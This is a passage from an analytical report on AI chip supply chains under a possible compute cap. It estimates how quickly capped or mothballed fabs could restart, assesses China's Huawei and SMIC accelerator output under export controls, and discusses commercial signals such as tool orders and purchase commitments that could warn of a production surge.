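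Unless the treaty sealed spare tools, firms under a long cap would have an incentive to move them to other work or strip them for parts. After a few years, a plant might be running full, with no spare capacity to restart. Inspectors who counted only wafers could mistake this for a loss of capability, because a newer memory process fits more bits on each wafer.

### Intel's empty fab in Arizona

Intel began building Fab 42 in Chandler, Arizona, in 2011 and completed the building in late 2013, according to the City of Chandler's *Semiconductor Industry Investment Timeline in Chandler*. The fab was meant to make 14-nanometre chips. Early in 2014, after installing heating and air conditioning, Intel decided not to bring in the production tools because it was unsure of demand. The building stayed empty until February 2017, when Intel announced that it would spend $7 billion to finish it. Intel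 expected this to take three to four years, according to Area Development's *Intel Invests More Than $7 Billion In Chandler, Arizona Semiconductor Factory* (2017). The fab became fully operational in 2020.

Having a finished building saved Intel about two years of construction, but the remaining work took more than three years. Part of that time was specific to Intel, which planned to use the fab for its 7-nanometre process and later equipped it for 10 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Long Awaited Fab 42 Is Fully Operational*. The 10-nanometre process was also years late. TSMC's second Arizona fab should complete the same stage in about fifteen months or somewhat more.

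Staffing also took time. Intel hired about 3,000 people over the 12 to 18 months before Fab 42 opened, bringing the site to 12,000, according to Evertiq. It could draw on roughly 9,000 experienced workers in the neighbouring fabs. A state would find it harder to staff a reopened plant that was isolated or in a country whose whole chip industry had shrunk.

### Four conditions of a capped plant

*Running below capacity* preserves nearly everything a fab needs to return to full production. The clean room stays clean, chemicals arrive on schedule, toolmakers keep their service engineers nearby and staff can check yields on each batch of wafers. The main losses are surplus workers and idle tools that the owner puts to other uses. Based on the memory-chip recoveries of 2024, a plant at 70 percent of capacity could probably reach full wafer starts in one to three months if it still had its crews,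 or in about six if it had to hire. This estimate would not hold for a fab running at 5 or 10 percent, where most tools would have stood unused for long periods.

A *powered but idle* plant makes no wafers but keeps its air filters, water purification and vacuum pumps running. The owner still pays much of the normal electricity bill and earns nothing. Engineers use measurements from production wafers to correct the tools, so without them the tools slowly drift out of calibration. Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, typically expire within a year. Workers get out of practice, and the best ones leave for other jobs. NXP took two weeks to restart after a planned stop, which is a reasonable minimum. Samsung took six weeks to return to 90 percent after an unplanned loss of power, which suggests that a leading-edge fab would need two to four months to regain full wafer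 starts, provided the staff have stayed.

In a mothballed fab, the tools remain in place without power. Engineers drain the chemicals, flush the gas lines with nitrogen and shut down the pumps. Over the years seals harden, moisture reacts with residues inside etching chambers and corrodes the metal, and suppliers stop making some spare parts. Most of the staff will have found other work. Nobody has published a restart time for a mothballed leading-edge fab, so this estimate relies on Naka, where Renesas needed 12 weeks to resume mass production in 2011 with thousands of outside helpers. Three to nine months seems plausible for the first product wafers, and six to eighteen months for full wafer starts. The eighteen-month figure reflects the time Intel needed to hire the workforce for Fab 42.

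A factory stripped of its tools is an empty building, which decays slowly if someone maintains it. Based on TSMC's plans in Arizona and Intel's experience at Fab 42, the first wafers would come 12 to 24 months after the state ordered new tools, and full output after two to three and a half years. If the old tools were in a warehouse nearby, the state would not have to wait for toolmakers, but it would still have to reinstall, align and test every machine, which might take around a year. Iran's centrifuges, many of which were stored under the 2015 nuclear deal, raise the same problem.

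| Condition | First product wafers | Full wafer starts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running below capacity | at once | 1–6 months | Memory makers, 2024 |
| Powered but idle, staff kept | 2–6 weeks | 2–4 months | NXP's planned stops, Samsung Austin |
| Mothballed | 3–9 months | 6–18 months | Naka 2011, hiring at Fab 42 |
| Stripped of tools | 12–24 months | 24–42 months | Fab 42, TSMC Arizona |

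All of these estimates assume that toolmakers cooperate. Without their help, a partly used plant could still run at full capacity for a while using its own stock of parts. A mothballed plant might never get its EUV machines working again, because ASML's engineers do much of the maintenance.

### Loss of manufacturing skill

A restarted fab can process as many wafers as before and still make far fewer accelerators, because a less experienced crew leaves more defects on each wafer. If its defect density were four times the figure assumed earlier for the H100, the same yield formula would give 12 good dies per wafer instead of 42. Good phone processors would fall much less, from 579 per wafer to 429. The fab could therefore supply phone makers while making less than a third as many accelerators as before.

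Some of the knowledge that keeps defects down is in the recipes and measurement records that every modern fab stores. The rest is in the habits of engineers who know which tool malfunctions after cleaning or which fault causes a strange pattern of failures. The best-known case of a government losing such knowledge is Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads that the United States stopped making around 1989 and needed again from 2000. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the product kept failing. They eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity that nobody had recorded as important, and that their cleaner ingredients no longer contained it.

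Fabs document their work far better than that plant did, and engineers can tell within weeks if a chip fails, so the plant is only a rough guide. Little know-how would be lost if only some fabs closed, because TSMC could train a new crew at a sister fab running the same process, as it has done for Arizona. But if a cap stopped a leading-edge process everywhere, there would be no running fab to train in, and the engineers who remembered the process would be older, scattered or employed elsewhere. Toolmakers would lose skills too, since a firm that sells no EUV machines for five years cannot keep everyone who knows how to build them.

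The evidence does not show how quickly an idle fab loses its expertise. After one year, most of its former engineers could presumably return and resume their work. After ten, a state would probably have to repeat part of the original development work. Wei's estimate of five to seven years to develop a new process and ramp up production would then be a more useful upper limit on restart time than any restart on record.

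### Permitting consumer chips, or dismantling the lines

A cap that allows phone and PC chips would prevent most of this decay. The leading-edge logic fabs would stay busy, their crews would keep their skills, and the toolmakers would keep their customers. If the treaty ended, the fabs would need accelerator masks and new wafer starts, but they would not need to be restarted. The same applies to ordinary DRAM lines. HBM stacking and CoWoS packaging lines would still decay because they have almost no customers outside AI chips.

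How much that slows a breakout depends on the order of the steps. Let L, M and P be the months until the logic, memory and packaging lines are ready to work. With the production times given earlier (about four months for logic, six for HBM and two for packaging and testing), the first accelerators arrive after

T = max(L + 4, M + 6, P) + 2 months.

If all the lines are ready on the first day, T is eight months, the same as the cold start estimated earlier. An idle packaging line adds no delay if it restarts within six months, because the wafers it needs are still being made. Stacking lines likewise add no delay if they restart within about four months, while the memory wafers are being made. Keeping the packaging lines idle but powered would therefore hardly delay a state that could start making wafers at once.

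The table applies the formula to several kinds of cap. It uses the restart times estimated above, except for replacing a packaging line, which takes nine to twelve months at 2026 equipment lead times.

| Condition when the cap fails | L and M | P | First accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs busy with consumer chips, packaging powered but idle | 0 | about 1 | 8 months |
| Fabs busy with consumer chips, packaging dismantled | 0 | 9–12 | 11–14 months |
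| All lines mothballed | 3–9 | 3–9 | 11–17 months |
| All lines stripped of tools | 12–24 | 9–12 | 20–32 months |

Dismantling only the packaging lines would delay the first accelerators by three to six months, about as long as mothballing every factory in the supply chain would, and people could still buy phones. The dismantling would have to cover Intel and the packaging contractors as well as TSMC. A state could secretly rebuild packaging lines more easily than a fab, because they are simpler to house and equip.

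The figures in the last column are for the first few accelerators. Production volume would take longer to recover, especially at a mothballed or stripped plant, where yields would start low. Stored parts could shorten the wait. A state with enough HBM in storage could skip the six months of memory production, and if its logic fabs were busy and its packaging lines intact, it would have its first accelerators after six months.

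Stripping the logic and memory fabs as well would delay a restart by nine to fifteen months more than mothballing would, but it would end the supply of new phones and computers that depend on those fabs. Some AI treaty proposals would still dismantle much of the supply chain. The delay might grow the longer the fabs stayed stripped, because the estimate of 12 to 24 months for new tools is based on toolmakers being as large and busy as they are now. If every leading-edge fab had been stripped for several years, ASML and its suppliers would have to rebuild their own production before they could supply new tools.

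## China's accelerators made without the most advanced tools

Every restart time above assumes that foreign toolmakers cooperate. China shows what a large state can make when many of them are not allowed to. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, and of HBM since December 2024. These controls are a milder test than a complete cut-off, because Chinese firms still buy many foreign tools, smuggle some parts and had time to stockpile.

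Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes most of their logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, is trying to supply their HBM.

### Printing 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines

The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print in one exposure is k₁ × λ / NA. The half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ depends on the process and is about 0.28 at best for DUV. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of 40 nanometres, or one line every 80 nanometres. The densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need a line every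 30 to 40 nanometres, which EUV can print in one exposure because its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

SMIC gets the same result by repeated patterning. A DUV machine prints a coarse set of lines, and the fab coats them with a thin film. It etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls of the lines, then removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, doubling the number of lines, and repeating the process gives four times as many. Further exposures cut gaps where the circuit needs them, and each exposure has to line up with the earlier pattern to within a few nanometres.

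The extra steps take time and create more chances for defects. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three months for comparable processes at TSMC. *China Semiconductor Fabrication*, an unsigned article on the website 7zi, puts the extra production time at 40 to 60 percent and SMIC's yield at 30 to 50 percent, but gives no source for either number.

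*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that ASML may still sell China an older DUV model that can make 7-nanometre chips if somebody, such as a government, subsidises the low throughput and yield. The chips would still be less dense than the most advanced ones. Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's best process in volume production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the 3-nanometre process that TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin.

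Defects spoil a larger share of large dies than of small ones. Epoch AI calculates that if SMIC gets a 70 percent yield on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, the same defect density would leave 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. That density is 0.26 defects per square centimetre, more than twice the rate assumed earlier for the H100. Huawei responded by shrinking its dies. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400. Counting only flawless dies, a wafer would yield enough for 7 of the 910C or 25 of the 950.

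### How many advanced wafers China can make

Neither SMIC nor the Chinese government publishes figures for advanced chipmaking capacity, and outside estimates disagree. Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*, quotes figures from the Wall Street Journal. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and Improve the News quotes the bank UBS.

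| Estimate | What it covers | Latest level, wafers per month | Later level or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Wall Street Journal | China's advanced wafers | about 30,000 in 2025 | more than 500,000 by 2030 |
| Nikkei | China's output at 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm | under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 in one to two years, 500,000 more by 2030 |
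| UBS | China's advanced capacity | not given | 150,000–160,000 at end of 2027 |

The estimates differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output, and the sources may also define "advanced" differently. Even so, anyone trying to detect a surge from press estimates would not know the starting level to within a factor of two.

The 2030 target reported by the Wall Street Journal implies growth of about 75 percent a year for five years. TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity at that pace, but its 3-nanometre capacity grows by only about 25 percent a year. New entrants start with little capacity. Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, should reach several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

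Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It bought through a network of related companies, some of which export controls do not cover. A state preparing a production breakout could hide purchases in the same way.

SMIC already has far more logic capacity than Huawei's accelerators use. If all of SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month went to the Ascend 950, at 25 accelerators per wafer, it could make nearly 14 million accelerators a year. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so the total would be around 7 million H100-equivalents, or 3 million using Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month. Yields may be worse, and the 950's other dies need capacity too. But Huawei will produce less than 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so even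 a much lower ceiling would exceed its output.

Phone processors use much of the rest, because their small dies suit SMIC's yields. Patel and colleagues argue that China could stop making them with little harm, since TSMC still makes the processors in Oppo and Xiaomi phones. Other accelerator designers would also use some of the wafers. Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival, aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

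### Home-made chips and chips built from imported parts

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and about 800,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI gives the same figure for 2025. Most of the 2025 output depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Estimates for 2026 vary more. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei plans to make 600,000 units of the 910C and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Patel and colleagues, writing in September 2025, expected fewer than 1 million accelerators unless more foreign HBM arrived. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, which matches what people familiar with Huawei's plans told the Wall Street Journal. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of that total by memory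 source. The last column counts each 950-series chip as 0.5 H100-equivalents and each 910C as 0.8, the value that Epoch AI's overall total implies.

| Accelerator, 2026 | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | 240,000 | 120,000 |
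| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

About 57 percent of the computing power comes from accelerators with Chinese memory, but only 14 percent from those with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI infers the volume of smuggling from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls its estimate speculative.

The memory in the 950PR is also in dispute. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei nevertheless used it for half of its units and limited those chips to prefill. In this stage the model reads the user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. A forecast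 of breakout capacity that counts only accelerators of the standard design can miss chips like these.

### Dies and memory bought in advance

Huawei obtained the TSMC dies by having another company, Sophgo, place the orders. Epoch AI estimates the purchase at about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. Patel and colleagues estimate that the purchase gave Huawei more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, enough for about 1.4 million 910C chips.

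China bought the HBM openly. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone, and China had 13 million in total when the controls took effect. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

If 80 percent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the memory alone could have supported about 1 million H100-equivalents. An inspector who counted only finished accelerators at the start of 2025 would have missed this potential stock. For comparison, Chinese companies held a total of 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Chip Briefing.

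A stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks is easy to hide. Each stack measures roughly 10 by 11 millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so their combined volume is about one cubic metre. Packed in protective trays, they might fill a shipping container. A data centre with a million accelerators is harder to hide because it would need more than a gigawatt of electricity.

A component stock has drawbacks as surge capacity, though. Huawei used its HBM over two years, for reasons that are not public. Limited packaging capacity, poor yields or deliberate rationing could each explain it. Stored parts also tie the owner to an old design. Most of the Samsung stacks were HBM2E, which fits the 910C but not the 950DT, so Huawei has to keep making the older accelerator to use them up.

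SMIC has probably also built up a stock of unused logic dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million of the 910C and nearly 500,000 of the single-die 910B. Huawei finished 653,000 of the 910C and about 150,000 of the 910B that year, using some TSMC dies as well. If the forecast for SMIC was right, a million or more logic dies were left without memory. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis projection that SMIC would make up to 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of 2025.

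If Huawei suddenly received HBM, it could turn those dies into accelerators in about two months instead of eight, and its packaging capacity would then limit production.

### The scarcest step

HBM is China's tightest constraint. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* finds that no Chinese company can yet make it in volume. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, by the end of 2026. Its yield is 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At those yields, a CXMT wafer gives about 30 to 45 percent as much usable memory as an SK Hynix wafer with the same number of dies. In tests, the new memory performed more like the older HBM3.

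Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that CXMT is an estimated three to five years behind the leading firms, and quotes an analyst who considers its HBM "unproven at scale". This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026. Those accelerators would need about a million HBM stacks, and Patel and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would make 2 million that year.

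CXMT has enough wafers, with three fabs that can each process about 100,000 a month, but it is short of the equipment that etches holes through the silicon and stacks the dies, and of experience in using it. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT started 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and will start 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Patel and colleagues note that the firm stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy the most important etching machines from Japan. A government that ordered CXMT to convert its lines to HBM would still face the same stacking limit as South Korea, with a lower starting yield.

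Packaging looks like less of a constraint. The Chinese contractors JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining dies directly to each other, copper pad to copper pad. There is less evidence for packages as large as an Ascend, and Epoch AI warns that its output estimates would become upper bounds if packaging or logic ran short before memory did.

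Prices and diplomacy both suggest that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's accelerator production. Smuggled HBM can cost Chinese buyers several times the normal price, according to The Standard, and four Chinese accelerator designers have raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

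Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, but 11 times as much in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM to grow from 2.7-fold to about 9-fold over the same period, so by 2028 Huawei's weaker chips would hold it back almost as much as its shortage of memory.

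### Accelerators on mature nodes

SMIC and other Chinese foundries make chips at 14 and 28 nanometres without multiple patterning on most layers, and no foreign supplier can stop them quickly. A state cut off from advanced tools might try to make up for slower chips by producing more of them. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, is a realistic guide to what a 14-nanometre design could do, because TSMC made it on a comparable process with a die about the size of the H100's. The V100 uses 300 watts and performs at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, so it takes about eight V100s to match the peak speed of one H100.

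For 28 nanometres, suppose that a die of the same size holds half as many transistors, does half the work and still uses 300 watts. Suppose also that each wafer yields 42 good dies, as calculated earlier for the H100, and that servers, networking and cooling bring total power to twice what the chips draw. The table shows what a state would need to match 100,000 H100s.

| To match 100,000 H100s | H100 | 14 nm | 28 nm |
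|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 790,000 | 1.6 million |
| Logic wafers | 2,400 | 19,000 | 38,000 |
| Electricity for the chips | 70 MW | 240 MW | 475 MW |
| Electricity for the whole site | 140 MW | 475 MW | 950 MW |
| Memory bandwidth per accelerator, at the H100's ratio | 3.35 TB/s | 0.42 TB/s | 0.21 TB/s |

Wafers would be the easy part of the 28-nanometre plan, which would take 8 percent of one month's capacity at SMIC. SMIC can process the equivalent of about 1.1 million 200-millimetre wafers a month across all its processes, according to AnySilicon, or about 490,000 wafers of 300 millimetres. Other customers would have to wait briefly, because SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and Hua Hong at 102.8 percent, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

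Electricity would be expensive, and its use would be hard to hide. The 28-nanometre plan needs roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, although that is less than 0.1 percent of what China generates. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres larger than about 10 megawatts. A state could stay below that size by dividing the chips among a hundred small sites, but it would then struggle to use them for a single training run.

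The accelerators would each need advanced packaging if they used HBM as their memory. At 30 packages per wafer, the 14-nanometre plan would take 26,000 packaging wafers and the 28-nanometre plan 53,000. The 28-nanometre plan would fill most of a month's capacity on TSMC's CoWoS lines as of the end of 2025, and China has no packaging capacity on that scale.

The need for HBM would also defeat the purpose of the plan. The 14-nanometre accelerators would need 790,000 stacks, at one stack each. Huawei could reach the same total computing power with 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, which use four stacks each, or about 800,000 stacks in total. The 28-nanometre plan would need twice as many. Moving to an older node saves advanced logic wafers, which China has to spare, but uses about as much HBM or more, which China lacks.

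LPDDR avoids both problems because it needs no stacking line and can sit on an ordinary substrate. CXMT's fastest version makes 10,667 million transfers a second, so a 64-bit package provides about 85 gigabytes a second. Five packages would give each 14-nanometre accelerator the bandwidth in the table, and three would be enough at 28 nanometres. Either plan would need 4 to 5 million packages, which CXMT could make in well under a month. Slow memory can be enough for weak chips because they need less bandwidth. The Ascend 950PR has half an H100's computing power and 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, which gives it nearly the same ratio of bandwidth to computing power as the H100.

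Eight 14-nanometre accelerators cannot replace an H100 when they have to work together. An H100 can read anything in its 80 gigabytes of memory at 3.35 terabytes a second. The eight accelerators have the same total memory bandwidth, but each can read only its own memory directly and must fetch the rest over links. When eight chips split one layer of a model, each does an eighth of the arithmetic but still has to receive almost all of the intermediate results, so the traffic per calculation grows nearly eightfold. Even the newest links are far too slow for this. Huawei's Ascend 950 can send about 1 terabyte a second, and building a link like that into a chip a quarter as powerful would take up much of its edge and power budget.

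Designers could put all eight dies in one package to shorten the links, but the package would then need 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth from outside. Supplying that would take forty LPDDR packages crowded around it, or a return to HBM.

Mature-node accelerators would be most useful for work that splits into independent pieces, such as running small models for many users. If they were used to train the largest models, much of their computing capacity would sit idle, so a nominal 100,000 H100-equivalents might deliver a small fraction of that. The chip design would also have to exist before the cap collapsed, because a new one takes years to reach production.

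### Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

China's share of the world's computing power has fallen under export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024, about 15 percent of industry sales over the previous two years. By the end of 2025 they held 1.16 million, about 6 percent of all sales since 2022. The early sales data leave out some suppliers, and neither figure includes smuggled chips, so the decline may be less steep. Bernstein, a research firm, puts China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14 percent of the American total, which would be roughly 10 percent of the world's.

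Patel and colleagues make the strongest claim that controls work. They calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for all its logic dies, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They favour stricter controls, and their lower figure left out the 750,000 accelerators that Huawei now makes with slower memory. Even so, Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two firms' best chips to widen from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027.

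Software adds to the gap. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei also admits that it cannot meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic suppliers they had ignored. Chip Briefing cites Morgan Stanley data showing that China's dependence on foreign AI chips fell from 90 percent in 2021 to under 60 percent in 2025, and could reach 25 percent within about five years. Executives who once dismissed Chinese chips told the Wall Street Journal that they now expect to use them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model comparable to Google's best on Chinese chips alone.

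Huawei also now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than before, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but he gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

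The controls have also pushed Huawei towards techniques that need no EUV. LogicFolding, its method of stacking two layers of logic, entered mass production in a phone processor in 2026 and raised transistor density by 53.5 percent, according to company data reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). Accelerators are harder to stack because they are larger and hotter, and Huawei does not plan an Ascend accelerator that uses LogicFolding until 2030.

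Much of this evidence concerns Chinese firms' share of Chinese purchases, which would rise when imports stop even if domestic output did not grow. It is weak evidence of whether China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls. The best test of the critics' case came in January 2026, when the United States began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the licences would allow just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese fabs would make that year. Beijing reportedly responded by tying some import approvals to purchases of domestic chips and warning firms against unnecessary foreign ones. China's drive for self-sufficiency evidently did not depend on the controls remaining strict, although years of restrictions may have made it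 permanent.

For the rest of this decade, export controls will probably reduce China's computing power by more than the domestic investment they prompt adds to it. That could change as China's own supply chain grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese firms start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with about 13 million sold by the whole industry in 2025. A cap that relied on foreign toolmakers to slow a breakout would constrain a country with that capacity much less.

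## Commercial signs that a production surge is coming

Huawei's purchases show that a determined buyer can hide some of its preparations. Most of the industry is easier to follow, because its largest firms publish accounts and have to buy tools, materials and memory long before they can sell more accelerators. Governments enforcing a compute cap could watch for those purchases, and could use the timing of each sign in past expansions to estimate how much warning they would get. Fairly good dates exist for two of those expansions, the packaging boom that began in 2023 and the memory shortage that began in 2025.

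### Tool orders

Lithography machines are among the first things a chipmaker orders. ASML takes roughly six to 18 months to fill an order, Toby Sterling of Reuters reported in January 2025. The chipmaker then needs perhaps three to six months to install the machine and prove that it works, and a logic wafer takes another five or six months to become a finished accelerator. On those figures, an order for an EUV machine comes 14 to 30 months before the first accelerators made with it.

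ASML's bookings rose from €7.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to €13.2 billion a year later, of which €7.4 billion was for EUV machines (ASML 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that price, the EUV bookings were for about 31 machines, which could support about 70,000 wafers a month if each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, as assumed earlier.

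The bookings were a better guide to 2026 sales than ASML's forecast. In January the company expected sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, but by October it expected €44 billion to €45 billion, more than a third above 2025 sales.

Outsiders can no longer use bookings as a sign, because the January 2026 figure was the last that ASML will publish. The company had announced the change a year earlier, calling the number too "lumpy", according to Reuters' *ASML to stop publishing most-closely watched metric* (2025). That description was fair, since bookings had just risen from €2.6 billion to €7.1 billion in one quarter. Sterling attributes the swing mostly to the likely timing of orders from TSMC.

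ASML still publishes its sales by country and by type of customer, but the figures cover only completed sales, as Heise's *Lithography systems* points out. Early in 2026, South Korea accounted for 45 percent of sales and memory makers for half. By the estimates above, a sale still comes eight to twelve months before the first accelerators made with that machine. ASML's sales figures would give no warning of a surge in packaging, which needs no EUV machines. Packaging tools come from other suppliers, with lead times of seven to nine months in mid-2026, according to Chen.

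### Construction, power and hiring

Construction of SK hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju had the longest lead time of any sign in the two episodes. SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would start building at the end of that month. The fab began making HBM in 2026 and will reach full capacity at the end of that year, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). First output therefore came at least 20 months after groundbreaking, and full capacity will come about 32 months after it. Local officials and the power company would have known about the fab before the announcement, because a large fab needs building permits and a power connection of 100 megawatts or more.

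Construction is a poor guide to timing, though, because chipmakers often put up buildings before they know when they will use them. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that it would bring forward the structural work on its new plants, open their cleanrooms in stages and move in tools as demand required. Intel left Fab 42 without tools for more than three years. An observer who took such construction as the start of a surge could be years too early. A surge could also come without new construction if a state converted existing lines.

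Hiring is a later sign. Intel recruited for Fab 42 over the 12 to 18 months before it opened, so job advertisements there gave roughly a year's notice. The notice would be much shorter if a company moved trained crews from a plant that already ran the same process.

### Purchase commitments, prepayments and substrates

Nvidia's reported commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose 53 percent in three months, from $7.27 billion at the end of April 2023 (*CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*) to $11.15 billion (*Q2FY24 CFO Commentary*). The amount it had paid suppliers in advance was a weaker sign, rising only from $3.40 billion to $3.81 billion.

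Neither figure was an early sign of the first jump in sales. Nvidia (2023) reported that data-centre revenue rose 141 percent to $10.32 billion in the same three months. TSMC must have started most of the wafers for those sales around the turn of the year, before Nvidia disclosed either total.

The commitments were more useful as a sign of what came next. In August 2023, Nvidia told investors that it expected supply to rise every quarter through its next fiscal year (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). A year later, its quarterly data-centre revenue had reached $26.3 billion (Nvidia (2024)).

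Nvidia's commitments grew much faster than its sales in 2026. They rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026), while data-centre revenue grew by 21 percent in the quarter to October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory contracts that run for several years. Longer contracts and higher memory prices raise the total without adding any accelerators, so the amount due within a year or so is a better measure of coming production. Nvidia expects to spend $203 billion of the total in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028.

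Supply commitments have also preceded a slump. During the chip shortage of 2021 and early 2022, Nvidia rushed to secure supply, mostly for gaming chips. The supply chain then "swung from severe shortage to excess", according to Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023). The company's gaming revenue fell by about half, from $3.62 billion in the quarter ending May 2022 to $1.83 billion in the quarter ending January 2023.

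Substrates are a more specific sign, because accelerators need unusually large ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus plans to increase the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Nvidia also agreed a deal worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging contractor Amkor. Both moves date from November 2026, so it is too early to measure how long before the added output they came.

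### Memory prices, stocks and long-term contracts

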